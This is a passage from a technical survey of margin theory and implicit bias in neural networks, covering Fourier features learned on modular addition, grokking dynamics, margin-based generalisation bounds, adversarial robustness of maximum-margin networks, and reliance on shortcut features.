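$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx2p\,\alpha\beta\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin\delta.$$

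(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.) No other frequency or neuron appears in these equations, so each wave grows independently. The misalignment shrinks toward zero, and both heights then grow faster and faster.

A small initial advantage can determine which frequency dominates a neuron. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are already aligned, with $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\beta$, so that $d\beta/dt=2p\beta^2$. If one starts 20% larger than the other, then by the time it has grown 100-fold, the other has grown less than sixfold and is 21 times smaller. He et al. call this a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They prove that when all frequencies start with the same magnitude, the one with the smallest initial misalignment dominates with high probability.

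This competition is closely related to the margin calculation. He and colleagues show that while all the logits are close to zero, the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus a multiple of the average margin, with all wrong answers weighted equally. Morwani and colleagues maximised the same average to find the best single neuron. Early training therefore increases this average, which for a given weight norm is largest when each neuron has one frequency. However, this is the average margin when the weights are near zero, whereas the theorems on implicit bias concern the smallest margin as the weights grow without bound. The exponential tail of the loss does not affect this early stage of training.

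He and colleagues assume that waves are the right way to decompose the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive this decomposition from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. If the first number is fixed at $a$, the label is the second number shifted by $a$. The leading terms of the gradient depend on the data only through such shifts. Shifts give the same result in any order, so their matrices share a set of eigenvectors, which are the Fourier waves. In these coordinates, the equations for early training separate into one small system per frequency.

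### What weight decay does to the competition

In Wang and colleagues' analysis of weight decay, a neuron keeps growing only if one of its frequencies would, without decay, have grown without bound before time $1/\lambda$. Otherwise the neuron shrinks toward zero. In their experiment, the training set contained 80% of the pairs, and a tenth of its labels were random.

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
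| 0 | Fits all the training labels, 0% on held-out pairs |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% on training and held-out pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalises well but no longer fits the random labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to converge |

Without weight decay, the normalised margin may still have been rising, but the slow growth derived earlier could make any benefit too small to see in a run of ordinary length. The run with a decay of 0.0005 is harder to explain with the dataset margin. That network has learned the addition rule but misclassifies training examples with random labels, so its dataset margin is negative.

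He and colleagues also followed a grokking run, with 75% of the pairs in the training set and strong weight decay. By about step 2,200, the network had fitted the training pairs. It was also right on held-out pairs whose mirror image $(b,a)$ was in the training set, because the two inputs share weights and the output is therefore the same for both orders. It failed completely on all other held-out pairs. Each neuron had already started to develop a main frequency, with noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed much of this noise and the test loss fell sharply, while the norm of the weights continued to grow. The norm began to fall only after about step 10,000, as the last errors slowly disappeared.

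The formula $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ describes large starting weights shrinking to ordinary size. In this run, most of the improvement came while the weight norm was growing, so the formula can't explain the timing of the improvement. The normalised margin could still have risen as the norm grew.

### Squared error produces the same waves

*Alternating Gradient Flows* studies two-layer networks trained from small initial weights on squared error, where the argument from exponential tails doesn't apply. Networks with squared activations trained on modular addition still learn Fourier features, in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

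The paper divides the neurons into dormant ones, too small to affect the output, and active ones. Each dormant neuron turns toward whatever best matches the remaining error, and grows faster the better it matches. With squared activations, growth is proportional to the square of the neuron's norm, so a neuron that starts twice as large needs about half as long to become active. The active neurons then reduce the error together, which changes what the dormant neurons respond to. The loss therefore falls in steps separated by plateaus. This two-step description is an approximation. The paper proves only for diagonal linear networks that the description matches gradient flow in the limit of very small starting weights.

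It isn't surprising that the two losses agree early on. For a one-hot target $y$ (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), the squared error of an output $f$ is

$$\tfrac12\|y-f\|^2=\tfrac12-f_{\text{correct}}+\tfrac12\|f\|^2 .$$

When $f$ is small, the last term is negligible and training raises the correct logit. Cross-entropy does the same, except it also subtracts the average logit. Frequencies therefore compete in nearly the same way under both losses.

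With a vanishing L(2,3) penalty, the global minimisers of the squared error can also be maximum-margin networks, whose neurons are single cosine waves. This holds when $1/p$ is subtracted from every target, so that the targets for each example sum to zero. The maximum-margin network constructed for Theorem 7, suitably scaled, produces exactly these targets. Every network that fits them exactly has a margin of 1 on all pairs, so none can have a smaller L(2,3) norm than this one.

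Fourier weights under squared error therefore don't refute the idea that training prefers solutions with small norms, but they do show that the loss doesn't need an exponential tail for these weights to form. A penalty may not be necessary either. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, notes that Gromov found periodic weights in 2023 using gradient descent without regularisation, and that other work obtained the same algorithm without gradient descent or a neural network. All these cases share the symmetry of addition.

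### The phases are in place before the network generalises

Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons on 30% of the pairs modulo 97, sometimes with wrong labels mixed in. He saved each network when it first reached 99% training accuracy and again at the end. From each neuron he extracted the main frequency and the phases of its three lists of weights. He then built an idealised network with no biases, using square waves for the input weights and cosine waves for the output weights, all of height 1. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out pairs over 15 runs.

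| Wrong training labels | Time of extraction | Trained network | Idealised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% training accuracy | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| None | End of training | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 30% | 99% training accuracy | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| 30% | End of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The first row is the most relevant to grokking. When the networks had just memorised their training pairs, the phases already contained much of the information needed for addition. An explanation that begins only after the training data have been fitted cannot account for this structure. In the networks with 30% wrong labels, the phases continued to improve even though the networks never generalised.

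But the idealisation itself raises accuracy, because it removes every other frequency and makes all neurons equally strong. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases, accuracy at the earlier point dropped to between 37% and 63%, depending on the share of wrong labels. The same procedure applied to random weights gives about 1%, so the phases carry information. Later training still has to clean up the weights and balance the neurons before the network can use that information.

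The maximum-margin prediction of cosines comes from Theorem 7, which covers squared activations, while ReLU favours flatter waves. Swaroop's finding that the input weights were almost binary, with intermediate values only where the sign changed, is therefore not evidence against the prediction. Take a ReLU neuron with three aligned cosine waves, and let $A$ be the angle between an input and the crest of its wave. Averaged over the other number, the early gradient on that input's weight is proportional to $\sin2|A|$. This is zero at the crest and largest 45° to either side, so the shoulders of the wave rise while the crest stays at the same height. He et al. saw the start of this flattening in ReLU neurons initialised at a single frequency, where small components appeared at three and five times that frequency.

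A rough margin calculation supports this. By Swaroop's formulas, a ReLU neuron with square input waves and a cosine output wave raises the correct logit by 0.203 on average, against 0.135 for three cosines. A square wave has $\sqrt2$ times the L2 norm of a cosine of the same height, but for the same total norm, the neuron with square input waves still has an average margin about 6% larger. If the output wave is square too, the average margin falls below that of three cosines. Nobody seems to have worked out the exact wave that maximises the margin of a ReLU network, so a square shape can't yet count as evidence for or against the margin theory.

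### Accuracy can rise while the training loss stays flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 ReLU networks, each with 512 hidden neurons, on 80% of the pairs modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. They fixed this period before starting the 20 runs, but chose it using held-out accuracy from earlier runs.

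The researchers used an unusual optimiser that took steps of fixed length, so the weights could keep moving even if the loss hardly changed. It updated the hidden weights by spectral descent, as in Muon without momentum, and the output weights by gradient descent. When the researchers replaced the hidden-weight update with an ordinary normalised gradient in deeper networks, the networks still generalised, but the loss fell as they did. In a one-layer transformer, the loss rose during the recovery only because a trained output scale was slowly decaying. The experiments show that accuracy can improve without a falling loss, but they don't show that this is usual.

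The average loss during the period was about 1.5, or more than 1,100 in total over the 768 training pairs. Lyu and Li's theorem requires a total below 0.69, so it can't explain the change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that similar recoveries can happen at any positive loss, however small. Their proof uses specially constructed starting weights and $p^2(p-1)^2$ neurons, or about 100 million for $p=101$.

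These runs nevertheless share the main feature of the late-move account, a large random start that shrinks slowly. The first layer started with a norm of about 768, and each update shrank it by 0.045%. At update 4,500 the remainder of the random start still had a norm of about 101, while all the training steps together could have contributed at most 58. By update 12,000 the remainder had a norm of 3.5. With a starting scale of 24, the formula $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ gives about 7,100 updates, and the networks reached 90% accuracy between updates 9,600 and 11,700. The agreement is reasonable, although the formula gives only an order of magnitude and its proof doesn't cover this optimiser.

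A flat loss doesn't imply a flat normalised margin. The norm of the first layer was probably above 100 at the start of the period and was at most 70 at the end. Reaching the same loss with smaller weights suggests that the weights moved to a direction with a larger normalised margin.

However, the networks generalised well before their hidden activations resembled those of a maximum-margin network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured how much of the variation in the activations depends only on the sum $a+b$. This share rose from about 2% to 11.5% during the recovery, compared with 40% in Theorem 7's maximum-margin network, which has squared activations. A separate output layer fitted to the hidden activations of the training pairs reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500, at least 3,000 updates before the networks themselves did. Useful features therefore formed before the networks'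 own output layers learned to use them.

### Destination and route

These results are compatible if the margin describes the solution training reaches and the dynamics describe how training reaches it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan read Theorem 7 this way, as describing the maximum-margin solution but not when the structure forms. He et al. regard their early-stage analysis as support for the margin calculation.

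He et al. also have some evidence about the solution that training reaches. They constructed networks of 128 equally strong neurons for addition modulo 23 and varied how many frequencies the networks used. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency and $7\times10^{-15}$ with all 11. Spreading the neurons over all frequencies and phases also gave the largest gap between the correct logit and the others. But this solution isn't the one in Theorem 7. Because the two numbers being added share input weights, the network also produces false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, half as high as the correct one, so the wrong answers don't all have the same logit.

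But the training dynamics may already explain most of what the maximum-margin solution was supposed to explain. All 35 frequencies appeared in Morwani and colleagues' experiment with 500 neurons, as the theorem predicts, but they would almost certainly have appeared even if each neuron had simply picked a frequency at random. The chance of any frequency being left out would then have been about 1 in 56,000, and only 1% even with the 280 neurons that the theorem requires.

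A better test would be how strongly the network represents each frequency. If frequencies were assigned to neurons at random, each of the 35 frequencies would get about 14 neurons, with typical deviations of nearly 4. The maximum margin requires every frequency to have the same total of cubed neuron norms, so frequencies with fewer neurons should end up with neurons of larger norm. If all neurons had the same norm, the totals would typically vary by about a quarter. The L(2,3) penalty may matter here. He and colleagues report that squared activations often make training unstable, with a few well-aligned neurons growing much faster than the rest.

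For addition modulo 113, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's one-layer transformers had only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies in the input to the output layer when held-out accuracy reached 50%. If the number of frequencies at the end of training depends on the random initialisation or falls as weight decay increases, competition between frequencies would explain that number more directly than a maximum margin that is the same for every run. This test isn't decisive on its own, because networks with different numbers of frequencies might have similar margins under the ordinary L2 norm.

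The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when the training set is small. With fewer than about 840 of the 5,041 pairs modulo 71, a lookup table has a larger L(2,3) margin than the full Fourier network, and a squared network with at least 1,680 neurons could represent that table. If such a network, trained with a weak L(2,3) penalty, still learned clean waves at all 35 frequencies, the maximum margin could not be the reason. If it formed waves early and later replaced them with something closer to a table, that would be strong evidence that the margin determines the final weights even when the dynamics determine the early ones.

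## Margins measured in image classifiers, and what they say about test error and robustness

The largest possible margin is known for modular addition but not for photographs. Researchers can still test whether the normalised margin keeps rising during training, and whether networks with larger margins make fewer errors on new images or withstand larger changes to their inputs.

### Margins that keep rising

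In 2019 Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, using random batches of 100 images. They removed all biases beyond the first layer, which makes the network homogeneous, and calculated the normalised margin by dividing the dataset margin by the product of the layers' norms. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 passes through the data. The normalised margin then rose slowly, reaching only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes.

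In a second run, they made the learning rate inversely proportional to the training loss. They raised the constant of proportionality by 15% after each pass that lowered the loss; otherwise, they lowered the constant and repeated the pass. This network fitted the training set after about 20 passes.

| Passes | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
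| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin rose 21-fold, while test accuracy fell slightly. In a 14-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the margin also rose while test accuracy stayed almost constant. Lyu and Li left this mismatch for future work.

The weights had not settled into a fixed direction even at a loss of $10^{-882}$. Between the last two rows, the raw margin, which is close to minus the log of the loss, grew more than sevenfold, while the product of the layers' norms grew only about threefold. If the direction had settled, both would have grown by the same factor.

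Robustness did improve. Lyu and Li attacked all five networks with a standard method that searches for the smallest change to an image, in L2 norm, that flips the prediction. For changes up to about 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1, each later network classified more of the altered training images correctly than the one before. For larger changes, the last network was sometimes no better than the three before it, though always clearly better than the first. On test images, the five networks differed noticeably only for changes above 0.2.

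Robustness grew much more slowly than the margin. Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and Lyu and Li suggest that this constant also changed during training. An attack can miss the smallest change to an image that would cause a misclassification, so these figures may overstate the true distances.

The more recent runs described in earlier sections also used small problems. Gronich and Vardi's 2026 CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, had only 4,096 training images. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, still uses Lyu and Li's runs as the example of how to test the margin theory on real networks, and describes a more specific prediction. Once the training error reaches zero, the margin measured on the last hidden layer's activations should keep rising, and the classifier's direction should approach a maximum-margin solution.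 Lyu and Li measured the margin of the whole network, so their figures don't test this directly.

### A bound on the test error

Why should a large margin reduce test error at all? Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that connects the two. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$, define the spectral complexity

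$$R=\Big(\prod_i\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_i\Big(\frac{\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm and $\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ adds up the L2 norms of the neurons' input weights in layer $i$. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $\|X\|$ the square root of the sum of their squared lengths, and $W$ the width of the widest layer. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, every threshold $m_0>0$ satisfies

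$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training margins}\le m_0\;+\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R\,\ln W}{m_0\,N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithmic factors. Multiplying one layer's weights by $c$ multiplies both $R$ and the margins by $c$, so the bound doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

The threshold can be chosen after training, so a few hard examples do little harm. In the earlier dataset, where one image had a margin of 0.1 and the other 49,999 had 10, setting $m_0$ just below 10 adds only 0.00002 to the first term.

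The proof replaces the infinitely many possible networks with a finite list by rounding each layer's weights so that the outputs on the training inputs barely change. Later layers can multiply the rounding error in one layer by at most the product of their spectral norms, which is why the bound contains that product. If a network has a large margin, its weights can be rounded coarsely without changing any prediction, so a short list is enough, and a short list is unlikely to contain a network that fits the training set by luck.

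The second factor in $R$ grows with the number of directions that a layer passes on. The 100-by-100 identity matrix and a matrix that passes on only one coordinate both have a spectral norm of 1, but the neurons' norms add up to 100 in the first and 1 in the second. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes a simpler alternative, which replaces each layer's largest singular value with the root mean square of its singular values. The result is the product-normalised margin, up to a constant that depends on the widths. The work proposes both versions only as candidate measures of complexity.

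The bound is far too loose to predict test error. Suppose all three layers of a network are orthogonal 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which preserve lengths, and the network has 50,000 training inputs of length 1. Then $R$ is about 5,200. The vector of logits has length at most 1, so no margin can exceed $\sqrt2$, and the term with $R$ is at least 113 before any hidden constants. Test error can't exceed 1, so a bound this large guarantees nothing. The quantity inside the bound could still be useful if it ranks networks correctly by test error.

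### True labels against random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones, using no regularisation and a constant step size of 0.01. The raw margins of the two networks had similar distributions, but after division by $R\|X\|/N$, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Normalised margins were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, consistent with MNIST's much lower test error.

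The margins for CIFAR-100 were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. No classifier can beat chance on random labels, but networks learn something about the real classes of CIFAR-100, so similar margins on two datasets needn't mean similar test errors.

During training the product of spectral norms kept growing, but the normalised margins appeared to settle. Weight decay had no visible effect on the margins. Bartlett and colleagues also added random noise to images, which flipped 5.86% of predictions for the 100 images with the smallest margins but only 0.04% for images with large margins. Random noise is a much weaker test of robustness than a search for the worst change to an image.

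*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) made a similar comparison with a VGG network, a plain convolutional design, on subsets of CIFAR-10. For all four norms it considered, the norm divided by the margin was larger with random labels than with true ones. The difference was most pronounced for the L2 norm and the L2 path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and sums the products.

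These experiments show that networks need larger weights, relative to the margin, to fit labels that follow no pattern. This was worth checking because a measure that failed here could hardly explain generalisation. But changing the labels changes the task, and the theory of implicit bias has to explain why one network does better than another on the same photographs with the same labels.

### Rankings across thousands of networks

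In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures predict a network's generalisation gap, which is its test error minus its training error. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, varying seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. Each setting had three values, giving 2,187 combinations. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. To represent a network's margin, they used the 10th percentile of the margins over the training set instead of the minimum.

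The table gives rank correlations with the gap, which range from −1 to 1. For the second column, Jiang and colleagues compared only networks that differ in a single setting, then averaged over the seven settings. Every measure except those in the last two rows is a complexity measure that should be large when the normalised margin is small, so under the margin theory their correlations should be positive.

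| Measure | All networks | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared product of layer norms / squared margin | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| Squared weight norm needed for a margin of 1 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| The same, leaving out the margin | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Spectral complexity from a margin bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm / squared margin | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
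| A hypothetical measure of depth alone | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The first row is the inverse square of the margin that Lyu and Li measured. The second row takes its $L$th root and multiplies by $L$. This is the squared norm that the weights would have after balancing the layers and scaling the margin to 1, so it is twice the objective of the minimum-norm problem. At a fixed depth, the two formulas rank networks in the same order. Across depths the rankings differ, and the first formula has a correlation of −0.91 with the gap while the second has 0.88. Whether a larger margin seems to predict better or worse generalisation therefore depends on which of two equivalent statements of the margin problem is used.

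Deeper networks in this collection nearly always had smaller gaps, so a measure could score well just by detecting depth. The last row shows how well such a measure would do. The second column is better evidence, and the minimum-norm version does well there. For comparison, the true gap with added random noise of standard deviation 0.02 scores 0.49.

Leaving the margin out of the formula made almost no difference. All the networks had stopped at nearly the same loss, so their raw margins were probably similar, and the norms did the ranking. At equal raw margins a smaller norm does mean a larger normalised margin, which is what the theory favours. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of a large margin from the benefit of small weights. The raw margin alone had a correlation of only 0.12 in absolute value. (The paper's tables print it with opposite signs. Its text takes larger margins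 to go with better generalisation.)

The results also depended on which setting changed. For the first measure in the table, the correlation was 0.74 when only weight decay varied and 0.58 when only the learning rate varied. For dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, it was −0.29. More dropout usually reduced the gap, but it increased the norms. Repeating the experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, gave similar results for the first two rows, with values of −0.50 and 0.11 for one and 0.56 and 0.39 for the other.

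Spectral complexity ranked the networks the wrong way round for all seven settings. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues "somewhat correlated with generalization performance in some cases" and says there is no reason to think it is the right measure. Lyu and Li cite a more encouraging result from Wei and Ma (2020), who improved generalisation with training that enlarged the all-layer margin. This margin measures how much one must disturb the activations of all the layers together to change a prediction.

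Jiang, Foret and colleagues ran the comparison as a public contest in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020). Entrants submitted code that computes one number from a trained network and its training set. The organisers ran it on hidden collections of networks for several image datasets, including flowers, pets and clothing. Some networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy differed by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

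The contest scored each measure by how much information it gives about which of two networks has the larger gap, once some of their settings are known. Accounting for these settings prevents a measure from scoring well merely by detecting depth. However, a measure that always ranks networks backwards gets the same score as one that always ranks them correctly. In the 2019 study, spectral complexity got the highest score of this kind among the main norm-based measures, although its correlation was strongly negative. A high score for a margin measure would therefore not show that networks with larger margins generalise better.

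### Networks found without gradients

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues questioned whether neural networks need gradient descent to generalise well. One of their methods draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. This is feasible only for small training sets, but the resulting networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained on such sets by gradient descent.

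If random search finds good networks, gradient descent can't be necessary for good generalisation. Whether the margin matters is a separate question, and a two-dimensional example shows how the two questions can have different answers. Suppose the inputs lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and a line through the centre determines their labels. The training examples rule out most directions for the classifier's weights and leave an arc of angle $\omega$ in which every direction fits them. Suppose also that the true direction is equally likely to be anywhere in this arc.

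The maximum-margin classifier is the direction in the middle of the arc. Its angle from the true direction averages $\omega/4$, compared with $\omega/3$ for a direction drawn at random from the arc. The error rate is proportional to this angle, so a random direction makes a third more errors on average. When the arc is narrow, a random direction has on average half the largest normalised margin.

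Most of the success in this example comes from the model and the data, which leave only a narrow arc of solutions. The arc shrinks as the training set grows, which helps both methods equally. The larger margin adds a modest improvement. The same may be true of networks, although we can't tell from a two-dimensional example how large the improvement would be.

Random search can also favour large margins, without using gradients. If it accepts only weights of norm one whose total logistic loss is below $\log(1+e^{-m})$, every accepted network has a normalised margin above $m$. Lowering the loss limit therefore selects directly for larger margins.

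To separate the effect of the margin from that of the training method, one would compare networks found at random with gradient-trained networks that have the same normalised margin. If the two groups have the same test accuracy, and it rises with the margin in both, the margin matters and gradient descent is just one way to enlarge it. If networks found at random generalise equally well whatever their margin, the margin explains little.

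### Small changes that flip the prediction

A network can have the largest possible normalised margin and still be vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that, on some datasets, this vulnerability affects every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem, even though robust networks can fit the same data.

The mechanism is easiest to see when the training inputs are exactly orthogonal. Take 500 inputs of length $R=28$ in 784 dimensions, half with each label. Without biases, the maximum-margin network computes

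$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b\cdot x),$$

where $a$ is the sum of the inputs labelled +1, divided by $R^2$, and $b$ is the same for the inputs labelled −1. Every training example has a margin of exactly 1. One neuron serves all 250 examples of a class because this is cheap: a separate neuron for each example would raise the squared weight norm about 16-fold.

Sharing the neuron also makes the network fragile. The vector $b-a$ contains a contribution from all 500 training inputs, and its length is $\sqrt{500}/R$. Moving an input labelled +1 along this vector lowers $a\cdot x-b\cdot x$ from 1 to 0 over a distance of only

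$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{500}}\approx1.25,$$

or 4.5% of the input's length. The same direction works for all inputs labelled +1, and the opposite direction for all the others.

A robust alternative uses one neuron with a bias for each training example:

$$g(x)=\sum_n y_n\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\frac{x_n\cdot x}{R^2}-\frac12\Big).$$

Each training input activates only its own neuron, even after any change to the input shorter than $R/2=14$. The network withstands changes 11 times as large as those that fool the maximum-margin network. But it needs 500 separate neurons, and its L2-normalised margin is about 440 times smaller than the maximum-margin network's when biases are treated as weights on a constant input of 1. A preference for large normalised margins therefore disfavours this more robust network.

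This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound. The largest product-normalised margin without biases is 0.89 here, so the bound guarantees only that changes shorter than 0.89 won't flip a prediction. Even the largest margin the architecture allows can be tiny compared with the length of the inputs.

A fragile network can also be accurate on new data. Frei and colleagues proved this in 2023 for inputs that form clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. New examples fall near the same centres as the training examples, so the trained network classifies them correctly, although small changes still flip its predictions. If we replace the 500 inputs in the calculation above with the centres of $k$ tight clusters, a change of about $R/\sqrt k$ flips a prediction, however many examples each cluster contains. For 100 clusters, that is about 10% of the input's length.

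Real photographs are far from orthogonal because pixel values are never negative, which gives most pairs of images large positive inner products. These proofs therefore don't explain every successful attack on an image classifier. They also don't contradict Lyu and Li's measurements, because longer training can make a particular network more robust as its margin rises, even though a different network with a much smaller margin would be more robust still.

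### Reliance on shortcut features

A shortcut feature agrees with the label in most training examples but not reliably elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a dataset built to study such features, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. Networks trained on it often rely on the background instead of the bird. Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that the preference for a large margin is a main cause of this behaviour in linear models trained with cross-entropy.

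A small example shows how a classifier can prefer the shortcut even when a perfectly reliable feature is available. Give each of 100 training examples three parts:

- a shortcut of size 10, whose sign matches the label in 95 examples and is opposite in 5
- a reliable feature of size 1, whose sign always matches the label
- noise of length 20, in a direction orthogonal to the noise of every other example

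The maximum-margin linear classifier gives all 100 examples a margin of 1, made up as follows.

| Source of the margin | 95 ordinary examples | 5 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| Reliable feature | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Memorised noise | 0.13 | 1.77 |

The reliable feature is small, so relying on it requires a large weight. Using the big shortcut and memorising the noise in the five exceptions needs smaller weights overall. This gives a normalised margin of 4.37, whereas the best classifier that ignores the shortcut reaches 2.24. On a new example, the noise points in a new direction and contributes nothing, so the prediction always follows the shortcut. If the shortcut matches the label in only half of the new examples, the classifier does no better than chance, while one that used only the reliable feature would make no errors.

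Puli and colleagues proposed to control the margin, for instance by adding a penalty on the squared output to the loss of each example:

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{\kappa}{2}m^2 .$$

The loss with this penalty has its minimum at a finite margin, the same for every example, so training no longer gains from ever larger margins. In a linear model with more training examples than input coordinates, noise generally can't make the margins equal. Only a model that uses the reliable feature alone can then give every example the same margin, so the penalty stops the model from using the shortcut.

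In the example above, however, the penalty has no effect, because the maximum-margin weights already give all 100 examples the same margin and are the shortest weights that do so. Gradient training from zero therefore ends in the same direction for any positive $\kappa$.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, make a more general argument that the margin isn't the only cause. When $\kappa$ is large, the outputs stay small, and $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is close to $\log2-m/2$. Up to a constant, the penalised loss is then

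$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\Big(m-\frac1{2\kappa}\Big)^2,$$

which is a squared error with a small target. As the penalty grows, the relative weights of a linear network's features therefore approach those learned with squared error. Squared error has no preference for large margins, but it can still favour shortcuts.

To show this, Lim and colleagues analyse data that form Gaussian clusters, with most examples in clusters that contain the shortcut. If the cluster centres are orthogonal unit vectors, the weight along each centre has absolute value $\pi/(\sigma^2+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. For shares of 95% and 5%, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05 when the variance is 1, a ratio of ten to one, but 0.99 and 0.83 when it is 0.01. The imbalance comes from the spread within clusters, because when examples are widely scattered, a direction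 that only a few of them support doesn't justify a large weight.

A two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in the plane behaved as this analysis predicts. With cross-entropy and a strong output penalty, its decision boundary approached the one learned with squared error, which still leaned toward the larger clusters.

Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of portraits in which the task was to recognise blonde hair. They measured how closely a set of labels matches the patterns that the network learns fastest, and found that the shortcut labels matched better than the true labels did. Some agreement was to be expected, because the researchers had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions on the test set. The measure also concerns speed of learning, and a large margin may favour the features that a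 network learns quickly.
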